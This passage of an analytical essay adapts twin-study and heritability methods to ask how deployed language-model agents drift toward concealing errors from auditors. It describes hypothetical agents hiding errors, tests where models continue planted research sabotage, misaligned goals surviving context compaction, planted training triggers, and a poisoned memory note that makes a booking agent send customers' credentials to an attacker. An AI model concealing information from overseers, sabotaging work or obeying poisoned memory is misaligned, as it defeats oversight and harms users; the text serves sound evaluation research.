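| Gap in points | 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 14.8 |

The gap stops growing at 15 points, where 3 + 0.8 × gap equals the gap. In general, a lasting difference of *d* grows to *d*/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the strength of the feedback. When *m* is 0.8, the feedback multiplies the difference by five.

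Identical twins raised apart would both have the 3-point advantage, and each would find similar surroundings. They would share all 15 points, so a researcher would see a large genetic effect.

The effect of a lasting outside influence would grow in the same way. If better schooling or more demanding work added a steady 4.2 points to every young Dutch man's score, the loop would increase the gain to 21 points. The effect of a temporary influence would fade. A program that raised a child's score by 10 points and then ended would leave a gain of about 3 points five years later (10 × 0.8⁵).

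The loop can also shrink differences. If a child who falls behind gets extra teaching, *m* is negative. With *m* at −0.5, the 3-point gap settles at 2 points.

These results depend heavily on *m*, which I chose for illustration. With *m* at 0.5, the gap would reach only 6 points, and the Dutch rise would need a steady push of 10.5 points. The model shows that high heritability and large environmental effects are compatible. To show that it explains the Dutch scores, researchers would need to measure how strongly people's abilities and surroundings affect each other. Block's complaint that little is known about which surroundings affect IQ applies here too.

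People also need a choice of environments to find one that matches their disposition. Scarr and McCartney claim that most differences arise this way among people with "a rich array of opportunities". A clever child in a village with one bad school can't pick a better one. Such limits may partly explain why genes seemed to matter so little among the poorest American families in Turkheimer's study.

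### Measuring the same twins twice

A single round of testing can't show whether differences are growing. For that, researchers test the same twins at several ages, and they also compare one twin's score at the earlier age with the other twin's score at the later one. Here are some invented correlations, with scores scaled to a variance of 1 at each age:

| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
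| Both twins at age 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both twins at age 14 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| One twin at 10, the other at 14 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Falconer's formula gives a heritability of 0.40 at age 10 and 0.60 at age 14. Doubling the difference in the bottom row gives 0.40, which measures how much the genetic influences at the two ages covary. Squaring this and dividing by the heritability at age 10 gives the part of the variance at 14 that comes from genetic influences already at work at 10, 0.40²/0.40 = 0.40. The other 0.20 of the heritability at 14 comes from new genetic influences, which Hagenbeek and colleagues call innovations.

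We can use the same numbers to calculate how much of the *change* in scores is associated with genes. If a child's own scores at 10 and 14 correlate at 0.70, the variance of the change is 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.70) = 0.60. The genetic part of that variance is 0.40 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.40) = 0.20. So a third of the differences in how much children's scores rose or fell relative to others is genetic, even though nobody's genes changed between the two tests.

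An innovation could come from genes that become active at puberty, or from genes that were already active but began to matter once the child could choose friends. Researchers can look for feedback directly with the design Hagenbeek and colleagues describe, which adds a path from a twin's behavior at one age to that twin's environment at the next. Without that path, estimates of genetic influence would tend to include the feedback.

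### Why the heritability of IQ rises with age

Haworth and colleagues combined IQ data from six large twin studies in the United States, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands. Heritability was 0.41 at an average age of 9, 0.55 at 12 and 0.66 at 17, while the share of variance attributed to the shared environment fell from 0.33 to 0.28 to 0.16. Bouchard (2013) estimates that heritability reaches about 0.80 and the shared environment's share falls to about 0.10 by the age of 18 to 20, and limits this conclusion to Western industrial democracies. Block reports Plomin's view that heritability doesn't rise because IQ tests become more reliable as children get older.

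Scarr and McCartney's theory predicts this pattern. As children grow up, they take over from their parents in choosing their surroundings. This changes the correlation between genes and environment from a kind that twin studies count as shared environment to a kind they count as genetic. The theory also predicts that adopted siblings will become less alike as they get older.

The earlier explanation, that adults live in more similar surroundings than children do, also predicts that heritability rises with age. But the differences caused by genes should grow if people are building their own niches, and stay the same size if environments are only becoming more uniform. IQ scores are a poor way to tell which explanation is right, because test makers rescale them to the same spread at every age.

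*Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* (Dolan, 2024) describes work by Nancy Segal and Elizabeth Pratt-Thompson, who tested three groups twice: identical twins from China adopted by different families, mostly because of the one-child policy; Danish identical twins who had grown up apart; and "virtual twins", unrelated children of nearly the same age who had grown up in one home since infancy.

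| | Pairs | Average ages when tested | IQ correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese twins apart | 15 | 11 and 14 | 0.51, then 0.81 |
| Danish twins apart | 12 | 51 and 52 | 0.64, then 0.74 |
| Virtual twins | 43 | 5 and 11 | 0.30, then 0.11 |

The Chinese twins' average gap fell from 11.9 IQ points to 7.9, even though they had spent several more years in separate families. The virtual twins' gap grew from 10.7 points to 14.1 while they lived in the same home.

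These results are all in the direction the theory predicts, but the groups are small. With 15 pairs, the margin of error around 0.51 runs from about zero to 0.81, so the rise could be chance. The Danish result suggests that such figures can drift a long way for other reasons, since 51-year-olds can hardly have made new niches for themselves in the 11 months between tests. The much larger twin studies are better evidence that heritability rises, but the Chinese twins are an example of what the process could look like. A teacher who saw only one twin's scores climb between ages 11 and 14 would naturally credit the school, but some of the climb may have been movement toward a level that the other twin, in another family, was also approaching.

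### Models that help to make their own histories

All three kinds of correlation have counterparts in deployed language models. The passive kind arises when a developer releases a cautious model with cautious default instructions, or when hospitals buy that model because of its reputation. Comparisons of models in ordinary use would then also reflect differences between their customers.

The evocative kind could matter a great deal to the purchasing company. Suppose one agent is unusually candid and mentions every error it finds. Its manager will have more to complain about than the manager of a more discreet agent. If the complaints lead the agent to write its rule about auditors, its trained candor will have led to the complaints that ended it. An engineer reading the logs would see a complaint followed by concealment and might reasonably blame the manager, but a less candid agent in the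 same office might never have drawn the complaint.

The active kind arises when an agent picks its tasks, chooses what to read or writes the notes that it will later reread, as Jeong's agent did when it revised its own personality file. Two models could behave identically in every test before release and differ only in how readily they turn one bad day into a general rule. Suppose model A has a 0.2 percent chance per working day of writing the rule about auditors, and model B has a 1 percent chance. An agent with the rule conceals the error in 40 percent of runs, and one without it in 3 percent. After 120 working days:

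| | Chance of having written the rule | Average concealment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 21% | 11% |
| Model B | 70% | 29% |

A difference of less than one percentage point per day has grown to 18 points. A test of concealment at release would have measured 3 percent for both models, because the difference between them was in how they write notes.

### Testing whether a model continues what it finds

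The feedback also depends on what an agent does when it finds misconduct in its own past. Researchers have begun to measure this with *misalignment-continuation tests*. They generate a transcript in which an agent starts to do something wrong, cut it off partway, and place it in a model's context as though the model had produced it. They then record whether the model continues the misconduct and whether it admits to the part attributed to it.

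The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a version of the test in which the agent has already begun to sabotage a piece of research in a simulated code base. Its researchers also check whether the model's reasoning matches its actions and whether the model suspects that it is being tested or that its history was planted. The early finding mentioned near the start, that frontier models sometimes continue such conduct, comes partly from this test.

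How often models continue misbehaving from one session to the next affects the outcome in the same way as *m* in the basketball example. If a model continues with probability *c*, an episode of misconduct lasts 1/(1 − *c*) sessions on average, which is 2 sessions if *c* is 0.5 and 20 if *c* is 0.95. A model that starts misbehaving in one session in a thousand would then misbehave in about 0.2 percent of all sessions if *c* is 0.5 and about 2 percent if *c* is 0.95.

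These tests measure only *c*. The researchers supply the beginning of the misconduct, so a high score doesn't show that the model would ever start misconduct on its own. Some of the continuation may also be role-play, because models readily continue a role that the conversation has established.

When a long task fills an agent's context, the agent can write a summary and continue from that, a step called compaction. In one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, an agent's misaligned goals survived several compactions, possibly because its own summaries carried mistaken assumptions forward. This is a single incident, and the summaries may not have been the only cause, because several agents also worked together through shared code repositories.

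Safety researchers disagree about how strong such loops will become. Some expect weak loops because the weights stay fixed, and it would be hard to find any note, even by searching for one, that turned a current commercial model into a consistent schemer. Notes that bring quick results should also crowd out notes that serve a distant aim, so sloppy work and gaming of tests are likelier to spread than a desire for power. Others argue that work done in deployment remains after a session ends, so later instances can build on it. This gives a model more reason to think about the long term than it has in a training exercise that disappears when it finishes. Neither side yet has measurements from months of real use, and the first argument would be much weaker if developers began updating weights during deployment.

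### Assigning a job or replaying a history

Assigning models to offices at random removes the passive correlation, because customers no longer choose their models. The evocative and active correlations remain, since each model influences its own experiences from the first day. Copies of one model would resemble each other partly because they provoke similar complaints and write similar notes. The disposition share would include that resemblance, just as the heritability of IQ includes the effects of surroundings people choose.

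Replaying a recorded history removes these effects too. How much it removes depends on how much of the recording the engineer holds fixed:

| What every copy receives | What a model can still influence | What a difference between models reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The same messages and the same notes | Only its answers in the final test | How each model responds to that history |
| The same messages, but it writes its own notes | Its memory | Response and note-writing |
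| The same job, with live suppliers and managers | Its memory and other people's replies | Everything, including the complaints it provokes |

If the engineer gave models A and B the same finished memory file, including the rule about auditors, both would conceal the error in 40 percent of runs. If the models instead wrote their own notes for six months, the 18-point difference would appear. Both results would be correct, because the first test measures how the models respond to the same notes, while the second also includes the effect of differences in the notes they write.

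The fixed history is better for finding out whether a particular kind of experience, such as a run of complaints about candor, can change a model. Every model gets the same experience, so a model's own conduct can't be the reason it had it. But a company choosing a model to handle purchasing should want a test that includes the loop between conduct and experience, because that loop will operate in every office. Models A and B would look equally safe in a test with a fixed history.

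After a few exchanges, a replay may also stop matching what the new model says. For example, the recorded supplier may accept an offer that the model never made. Models can sometimes recognize that someone has planted part of their history, and may then behave differently. Live conversations avoid the mismatch, but the engineer can no longer give every copy the same experience.

Testing the same models both when they write their own notes and when they don't would show where to intervene. If models A and B differed only when they wrote their own notes, the company could have a person approve each new rule before it entered memory and keep using model B without waiting for the developer to retrain it.

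## Which questions about cause have an answer

Even after many replays, the purchasing company's manager will probably still ask whether training or use was to blame for the concealment. The manager could mean either which of the two explanations is right or how much of the blame belongs to each. Lewontin thought that confusing these two questions had caused much of the trouble over nature and nurture.

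Lewontin's example of a choice between explanations comes from medicine. A disorder may come from two copies of one rare, harmful gene variant, or from ordinary variants acting together with the patient's surroundings. Doctors may struggle to tell which, and Lewontin thought it was still unclear how sharp the line between the two kinds of case was. But the question is worth asking, because the treatment and the risk to the patient's future children may depend on the cause.

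The answer distinguishes two kinds of genetic basis, a single variant with a large effect and many variants with small effects. It doesn't separate genes from environment, because both contributed to the disorder in each group of patients.

Lewontin argues that if causes interact to produce a single event, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much of the event each one caused. For example, if one person lays the bricks of a wall and another mixes the mortar, we can't say how much of the wall each one built.

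### Planted triggers and corrupted memories

Some questions about AI models are choices between explanations. Suppose someone tampered with a model's training data so that the model conceals errors whenever a certain phrase appears. An engineer can give the phrase to copies of the model that have never been deployed, and to a version trained without the suspect data. If the copies conceal errors and the other version does not, the model contains a planted trigger. The phrase still had to appear during deployment, so training and deployment both contributed to each concealment, but the engineer knows what is wrong and which copies have it.

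A corrupted memory is similar. In one *DriftGuard* example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five notes before paying for a flight. One note looks suspicious to automated filters but is harmless. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the customer's credentials there. To find which note caused the leak, the researchers return the agent to its state just before the action, rewrite one note to remove any harmful instruction, and continue the run both with and without the change. Only rewriting the routine-looking note stops the leak.

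This test changes one note at a time, so it works best when a single note is responsible. If either of two notes is enough to cause the leak, rewriting just one doesn't stop it, so neither looks responsible. If the leak needs both notes, rewriting either one stops it, and each looks wholly responsible. Attackers can exploit this, and *DriftGuard* cites an attack that spreads its instructions over several notes that look harmless individually. The engineer would have to rewrite notes in combination, and even then could conclude only that the notes caused the leak together.

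In the purchasing case, the engineer might find in the logs that a supplier's document put the rule about auditors into the agent's memory. That would identify the cause, much as a gene test can. But if the agent wrote the rule itself after the manager complained, there is no single cause to find. The complaint and the agent's tendency to turn complaints into rules were both necessary, so the question of what percentage is due to each has no answer.

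### Replies to Lewontin

Sesardic, who defended Jensen's logic, replied to Lewontin in 1993. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) recounts Sesardic's main point, that a cause in one population is still a cause even if it would have no effect elsewhere. To establish a local cause, researchers need only show that a difference in one factor makes a difference to another in that setting.

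Oftedal finds this convincing and compares it to pressing a key on a keyboard. The key press moves the cursor, but only because of wiring and software that people usually don't mention. Heritability studies treat genetic differences like the key press and everything else as background conditions, like the wiring. Lewontin worries that those conditions may change.

In the example of hostile users, only model B shifts, and only after hostile users. When half the histories are hostile, the model accounts for 33 percent of the variance. This share reflects a causal fact about the company, since replacing model B with model A would stop every shift. But the share also depends on the mix of histories, and it rises to 82 percent when 90 percent of them are hostile.

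Sesardic also argues that researchers can apply a heritability estimate to similar environments, and that genetic and environmental effects often add up. Oftedal accepts neither claim, because it is hard to tell whether two environments are similar in the ways that matter for a trait like IQ, and because Sesardic's evidence for additivity is mostly that other researchers have had trouble finding interactions. Oftedal does agree with Sesardic that the estimates can be useful. Sesardic's example is cancer research, where an estimate can suggest which causes to study next. Freese also thinks, rightly it seems, that Lewontin was wrong to call the estimates useless, provided people read them as facts about a population.

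Waters (2007) argues in *Causes that Make a Difference* that biologists single out genes, even though the rest of the cell is just as necessary, because in some populations only the genes differ. In classic experiments on fruit flies, for example, many things could have altered eye color, but only one gene varied among the flies, so that gene caused the differences in their eye color. Waters calls such a cause an *actual difference maker*.

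Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, illustrates the idea with skin damage. People differ in sun exposure and sunscreen use, which accounts for some of the differences in damage. The sun's total output of ultraviolet light also causes damage, but it is the same for everyone, so it can't explain why one person has more damage than another.

By this standard, user behavior would be the sole difference maker if a company ran only model B, and the choice of model would be if all its users were hostile. When both vary, both are difference makers, and Waters's account provides no way to divide the credit between them. Robert Northcott objects in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (2009) that choosing a population limits which causes are allowed to vary, as well as choosing which effect to explain. For example, leaving out the flies that lack a necessary protein makes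 the gene look special. The purchasing company should therefore say which offices and models an explanation covers.

The philosopher James Woodward treats causes as things one could use to change an outcome. On this account, which Ward adopts, X causes Y if an *intervention* on X would change Y while other factors stay fixed. An intervention sets X from outside, cutting it off from whatever normally controls it, and affects Y only through X. Deleting the purchasing agent's whole memory is an intervention on its memory, but a poor test of the rule about auditors, because it also removes everything else the agent had noted. To test the rule, the engineer should delete only the rule.

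For each kind of copy in the hostile-users example, we can ask what a single change would have done:

| Copy | Its shift | With the other model | With the other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, hostile users | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, friendly users | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Model A, hostile users | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Model A, friendly users | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, changing either the model or the users would have prevented the shift, so both are causes of it. In the last row, only changing both would have produced a shift. Although every cell has a definite value, the table doesn't determine what fraction of the 20 points is due to the model. Of the three replies, Woodward's account is the most useful to the engineer, because it identifies what to change.

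Ward extends the account to differences between individuals, where explaining variation means finding causes that someone could intervene on to reduce it. Both the model and the users are such causes here. But with half the users hostile, standardizing on model B would raise the variance, as Lewontin warned, so an explanation should specify the setting as well as the variable. Reducing variation may also be the wrong goal for a company. If every agent concealed errors in 40 percent of runs, there would be no variation to explain, but the company would be worse off.

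### Counterfactual heritability

Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, put Woodward's sort of question into a single number. Imagine giving a person a different genotype, drawn at random from the population, while everything in their environment stays exactly the same. *Counterfactual heritability* measures how much the person would differ, on average, from this imaginary counterpart:

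ξ = Var(Y(G) − Y(G′)) / 2Var(Y)

Here Y(G) is the person's trait with their own genotype G, and Y(G′) is their trait with the substitute G′. The 2 is there because the average squared difference between two people picked at random is twice the variance. So ξ is 0 if swapping a person's genes never changes the trait, and 1 if it changes the trait as much, on average, as two strangers differ.

We can calculate it for the hostile-users example by swapping models instead of genes. Half the copies have hostile users, and the model matters only for them. A random replacement is the other model half the time, so a quarter of swaps change the shift by 20 points, and the average squared difference is 400/4 = 100. The total variance is 75, so two copies picked at random differ by an average squared distance of 2 × 75 = 150. The model's score is therefore 100/150, or 0.67.

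Lei and colleagues point out that the same measure can apply to environments. Swapping histories matters only for the half of the copies that run model B, and a random draw again changes the history half the time, so the history's score is also 0.67. The two scores add up to 133 percent, so they can't be shares of a whole. They overlap because both include the interaction, which is a third of the variance. Any shift that needs both model B and hostile users would disappear if either one changed.

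Most measures of heritability include only the main effect of genes. In the hostile-users example, the difference is largest where hostile users are rare:

| Hostile histories | Model's main effect | Model's score (ξ) | History's score (ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Where hostile users are rare, the score of 0.53 is a better guide than the 5 percent, because the few shifts that occur would all disappear with model A. But the scores change with the mix of users, as Lewontin would expect. Lei and colleagues think they should, since heritability describes a population.

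The result also depends on where the substitute genotype comes from. For people, Lei and colleagues suggest drawing it from the same parents, because chance decides which of the parents' genes a child inherits. The person is then compared with an imaginary fraternal twin, who on average already shares half of the person's genes. If there is no interaction, the score is half the heritability that Falconer's formula gives, or 0.25 for the anxiety questionnaire. An engineer would similarly have to choose whether to replace model B with one of its fine-tuned relatives or with a rival company's model.

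### Why data on people give only a range

Nobody can observe the same person with two genotypes. Suppose half the population carries a gene variant, and exactly half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers are anxious. The variant may do nothing, so that everyone would be the same with either version. Or it may make some people anxious and protect an equal number, so that everyone would be the opposite with the other version. The counterfactual heritability is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the data would be the same in both. Even editing people's genes at random would not show which case was true, because each person would still be observed with only one version.

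Researchers can narrow the range by measuring environments. If the variant harms children in crowded homes and protects children in quiet ones, data that include crowding will reveal both effects. Lei and colleagues calculate an example in which a gene's effect depends on one feature of the environment and the true value of ξ is 0.45. Without measurements of that feature, the data show only that ξ lies between 0.39 and 1. Measuring it narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.75. The upper limit falls because genes can't explain variation that a separate, measured influence already explains.

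Lei and colleagues say that no real experiment can give two individuals exactly the same environment. An engineer can come much closer by replaying one recorded history to copies of several models. In the earlier example, the model contributed 4 units of variance, the history 3, their interaction 2 and noise 1. Because the engineer knows which history each copy received, the model's score must be at least (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6. It can't be more than 0.7, since the history alone explains 0.3 of the variance. The remaining uncertainty of 0.1 comes entirely from the noise, because nobody can say how the random draws that led one model to its answer would have affected another.

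### Splitting the credit for one case

A manager who still wants percentages can get them from the *Shapley rule*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a cooperating group's winnings among its members. The rule adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each cause the average change that follows when it is added.

A copy of model B shifted by 20 points after hostile users, while a copy of model A with friendly users did not shift. To divide the 20 points between model and history, we can start from the second case and change one factor at a time. If we change the model first, the shift appears only when we then make the users hostile, so we attribute all 20 points to the history. Changing the users first attributes all 20 to the model. Averaging the two orders gives 10 points each.

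This split is a convention. It depends on choosing to count both orders equally and to start from model A with friendly users. A company might instead start from a typical deployment, in which half the copies run model B and 10 percent of users are hostile. The average shift there is 1 point. The expected shift rises to 2 points if we know only that the copy runs model B, to 10 if we know only that its users were hostile, and to 20 if we know both. Counting both orders equally then attributes 5.5 points to the model and 13.5 to the history, for the same copy and the same events.

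Such a rule can be useful if a developer and a customer have to share the cost of an incident and agree on the starting point beforehand. But it is a poor guide to repairs. Either replacing the model or keeping hostile users away would remove all 20 points of the shift, not half of them as the 50/50 split might suggest.

### Questions that experiments on copies can answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment with two students, one 6 feet 2 inches tall and the other 4 feet 2. Someone clones both and raises each clone in the other student's environment. If the clones grow to the same heights as the originals, genes explain the difference. If both clones reach 5 feet 8, genes and environment both matter.

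Lewontin considered such measurements impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can test one genotype in a variety of environments. They are routine with language models. Suppose a copy of model B met hostile users and shifted by 20 points, while a copy of model A met friendly users and didn't shift. If an engineer then gives a fresh copy of each model the other's history and neither shifts, the 20-point difference disappears.

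The manager's question about blame can therefore be replaced by four others that have answers:

| Question | Experiment | Answer for the copy of model B that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Would this copy have changed under another history? | Give other histories to fresh copies of the same model | Not with friendly users |
| Would another model have changed under this history? | Give this history to copies of other models | Model A would not |
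| Over which range of histories does this model stay put? | Give the model many different histories | Only friendly ones |
| Which intervention prevents the change? | Replay the history with each proposed remedy | Replacing the model, or keeping hostile users away |

The answers are more useful together. Suppose the purchasing agent's history would also lead every rival model to conceal errors. Buying a different model would then waste money, even though training must have contributed something to the behavior. If only this model conceals errors after that history, the developer should warn its other customers, including those whose agents still behave well.

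The remedy doesn't have to reverse whatever produced the change. Having a person approve each new rule might stop the concealment, although nobody would say the lack of an approver caused it. The engineer should also check a remedy for side effects. Editing every complaint out of the notes could prevent the rule about auditors but also leave the agent unable to learn from its mistakes.

The answer about range holds only for histories like those tested. If 300 histories drawn at random from a company's real logs produce no change, the true rate of change in such histories is probably below 1 percent, but an agent that encounters thousands of them might still change dozens of times.

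### What sampling randomness leaves uncertain

Models sample their answers, so an experiment shows how often copies of a model change, but the manager wants to know why one agent changed. EGAP's research methods guide, *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, warns that it is easier to learn the effects of causes than the causes of effects.

Suppose the engineer replays the six months to 400 fresh copies, leaving the manager's complaints in for half of them and editing them out for the other half. Fifty copies in the first group write the rule about auditors, and 20 in the second. The complaints raise the chance of writing the rule from 10 to 25 percent, and the margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 7 points.

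The replays give only a range for the chance that complaints caused the rule in the original agent, from 60 to 100 percent. If complaints never stop a copy from writing the rule, about 20 of the 50 copies that wrote it would have done so anyway, and the complaints made the difference for the other 30, or 60 percent. But complaints might make some copies more cautious. The copies that write the rule without complaints could then be ones that complaints would have stopped, in which case the complaints caused the rule in all 50. More replays would make the two limits more precise but wouldn't bring them together, for the same reason that data on people give only a range for counterfactual heritability.

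Reusing the original random draws may not avoid this. *DriftGuard* gives both versions of a run the same *seed*, the number that fixes the sequence of draws, but it still repeats each pair of runs and takes a majority vote. The repeats are useful because once the two versions produce one different word, the same draws act on different texts, and the runs may then have little in common. Changing a comma in an unrelated note could also change whether the agent writes its rule.

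A single pair of runs with the same seed is therefore weak evidence that a complaint mattered. The engineer can strengthen it by adding a third version that keeps the complaint but changes something irrelevant. If editing an unrelated note removes the rule nearly as often as deleting the complaint does, the original agent adopted the rule mostly by luck.

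## A crossed experiment on value change, worked through

An engineer can ask these questions about several models at once with a crossed experiment, in which copies of every model go through every history. The experiment below and its results are imaginary. It has three base models from different developers and three histories, each three months long. In the routine history, the agent handles ordinary orders and invoices. In the adversarial history, managers and suppliers press it to hide things. In the journal history, it does routine work, writes down what it learned each day and rereads those notes, so its note-writing habits affect its result.

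Ten copies of each model go through each history, which takes 90 copies. The engineer tests every copy before and after, in a fresh session with its memory attached, and scores from 0 to 100 how ready it is to conceal information from an auditor. The table gives the average rise in that score:

| | Routine | Adversarial | Journal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
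| Model 3 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.67 |

On average, the adversarial and journal histories look equally harmful. But model 2 barely changes under adversarial pressure and changes a great deal when it keeps a journal, while model 3 changes most under pressure.

### Dividing the variation

If the effects of model and history were additive, we could predict each cell from the averages. Model 2 is 0.33 points above the overall average rise of 4.67, and the journal history is 1.33 above it, so model 2 would rise by 4.67 + 0.33 + 1.33 = 6.33 points after keeping a journal. It rose by 9, and the extra 2.67 points are the interaction.

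We measure the total variation by squaring each cell's distance from the overall average and adding the squares, which gives 98 for the nine cells. The three models' averages lie −2.67, 0.33 and 2.33 from the overall average, and the squares of these distances add up to 12.67. Each model fills three cells, so differences between models account for 3 × 12.67 = 38 of the total. The same calculation for the histories gives 32. The remaining 28 is the interaction between model and history.

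Some of this is noise. Suppose scores for copies in the same cell have a standard deviation of 4, or a variance of 16. The average of ten copies then has a variance of 1.6, so the cells would differ a little even if neither model nor history mattered. To find how much noise to expect in each part, we multiply 1.6 by the number of independent comparisons in it, which is two for three models, two for three histories, and 2 × 2 = 4 for the interaction:

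| | Sum of squares | Expected noise | Remainder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 38 | 3.2 | 34.8 | 41% |
| History | 32 | 3.2 | 28.8 | 34% |
| Interaction | 28 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 25% |
| Total | 98 | 12.8 | 85.2 | 100% |

These shares leave out the variation among copies in the same cell, which is larger than all the other variation combined. The remainder of 85.2, spread over nine cells, is a variance of about 9.5, compared with 16 within cells. The model therefore accounts for about 15 percent of all the variation among the 90 copies, not 41 percent. Some of the variance within cells is test noise, and some is real difference between copies that wrote different notes.

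### Changing the list of histories

If the engineer had not thought to include the journal history, only the first two columns would remain, and the raw sums of squares would be 28 for the model, 24 for the history and 12 for the interaction. If the engineer had left out the adversarial history instead, the sums would be 19, 24 and 9.

| Histories in the experiment | Model | History | Interaction |
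|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 39% | 33% | 29% |
| Without the journal | 44% | 38% | 19% |
| Without the adversarial history | 37% | 46% | 17% |

The first row differs from the shares above because it includes the noise. The models are the same in every row. Without the journal column, model 2 would also look like model 1, since pressure raises both models' scores by 2 points over routine work. The company would then learn about model 2's weakness only after turning journals on.

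The engineer should therefore choose histories that match real use, preferably by sampling from the company's logs, and add a few extreme ones. The engineer should also weight the averages by how common each history is. If 90 percent of the company's deployments are routine, 8 percent are adversarial and 2 percent include a journal, the average rises are about 1.2, 2.3 and 3.7 points for the three models, instead of 2, 5 and 7. Model 2 would be the worst choice for a company that planned to have every agent keep a journal.

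### Why interactions take more copies

Suppose the experiment had two models and two histories, with ten copies in each cell. The main effect of history compares the average of 20 copies with that of the other 20. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 1.26 points. The interaction is the difference between the two models' responses, so it combines four averages of ten copies each, and its standard error is 4 × √(4/10) = 2.53 points.

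The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of copies, so the engineer would need 40 copies per cell to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effect is measured with 10. If the interaction is also only half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally reliably takes another fourfold increase, to 160 copies per cell. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized this rule of thumb, which he explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

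The multiple depends on what the engineer compares the interaction with. A single model's response to pressure has a standard error of 1.79 points, and the interaction's is only 1.4 times as large. *is the power to test an interaction effect* (2019) makes the general point that the apparent disadvantage depends on how an analyst defines the main effect. The number of copies needed also depends on the shape of the interaction. Pressure raises model 3's score by 8 points and model 2's by 2, and testing the 6-point difference as reliably as the 8-point effect takes about 3.6 times as many copies per cell. If pressure had instead lowered model 2's score by 8 points, the difference would be 16, and testing it would take half as many copies as the 8-point effect needs. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives a similar example from psychology, in which a condition reduces an effect by 70 percent.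 If 100 people were enough to study the original effect, showing the reduction would take 800.

Small experiments therefore tend to miss interactions. With ten copies per cell, chance would produce an interaction as large as the one in the table only about 3 times in 1,000. With three copies per cell and the same averages, it would do so about 3 times in 10, while the model's main effect would still just pass the usual threshold for significance. Wahlsten (1990), in *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction*, criticized researchers in human behavior genetics for treating a failure to detect an interaction as proof that effects add. Making that assumption here would mean predicting a rise of 6.3 points for model 2 after either pressure or journaling, when the actual rises are 4 and 9. In medicine, *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns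 that trials too small to detect interactions can give a false sense of consistency.

The opposite mistake is to infer an interaction because an effect is statistically significant in one model but not in another. Compared with routine work, the journal raised model 3's score by 4 points and model 1's by 1 point, each with a 95 percent margin of error of 3.6 points. Only the effect on model 3 is significant. But the two effects differ by 3 points with a margin of 5, so the data don't show that the models respond differently to the journal.

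### Why more copies don't make up for few models

Compared with routine work, pressure raised the three models' scores by 2, 2 and 8 points, an average of 4. If the engineer only wants to know about these three models, the margin of error is about 2.1 points, because each history's average comes from 30 copies.

If the engineer wants to know what pressure does to language models in general, the evidence is three numbers, 2, 2 and 8. Their average is 4 points and their standard deviation is about 3.5, so the standard error of the average is 3.5/√3, or about 2. Three numbers are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, so statisticians widen the margin to about 4.3 standard errors, or 8.6 points. The average effect could easily be zero or negative.

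More copies would make each of the three numbers more precise but wouldn't show how a fourth model responds, so even unlimited copies would only reduce the margin to about 7.4 points. Using more models would help far more. Ten models with three copies for each of the two histories use 60 copies, the same as three models with ten copies for each, and would have a margin of about 3.2 points if models in general vary as much as these three seem to.

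Haase and colleagues relate a similar error in studies of prompts to what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy, which is treating a sample of items as if it were the whole population of interest. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. NIST now asks evaluators of AI systems to say which one they mean. The estimate for all questions has a wider margin of error because the test questions are only a sample. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the test but not on the wider set of questions. The same reasoning applies to samples of models.

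The limit applies to histories as well. If all 30 copies in the adversarial column replay one recording, the engineer has learned only about one difficult quarter at one company. It would be better to collect ten recordings of each kind and give each of a model's ten copies a different one, using the same ten for every model.

### Choices to make before starting

The closest real example of such care is Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice in which the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. He then measured how often each model declined to seek more power or resources than a task needed, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests.

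The experiment needs a control group because scores can rise just from repeating the test. Ten more copies of each model should therefore take both tests with no history in between. If model 3's control copies also rise by 3 points, its routine work had no effect. The engineer also needs the routine history, because any kind of activity can change a model. In Kaplan's study, fine-tuning on entirely correct advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan therefore compared the models trained on harmful advice with models trained on correct advice. Comparing them with the original models would have made that drop look like an effect of the harmful advice. The routine history serves the same purpose in the imaginary experiment.

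Wiping an agent's memory at the end of its history doesn't create a useful comparison group. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that edit their own descriptions, points out that after the original description is restored and the memory cleared, the model receives exactly the same input as the control. The two will therefore match regardless of what happened in between.

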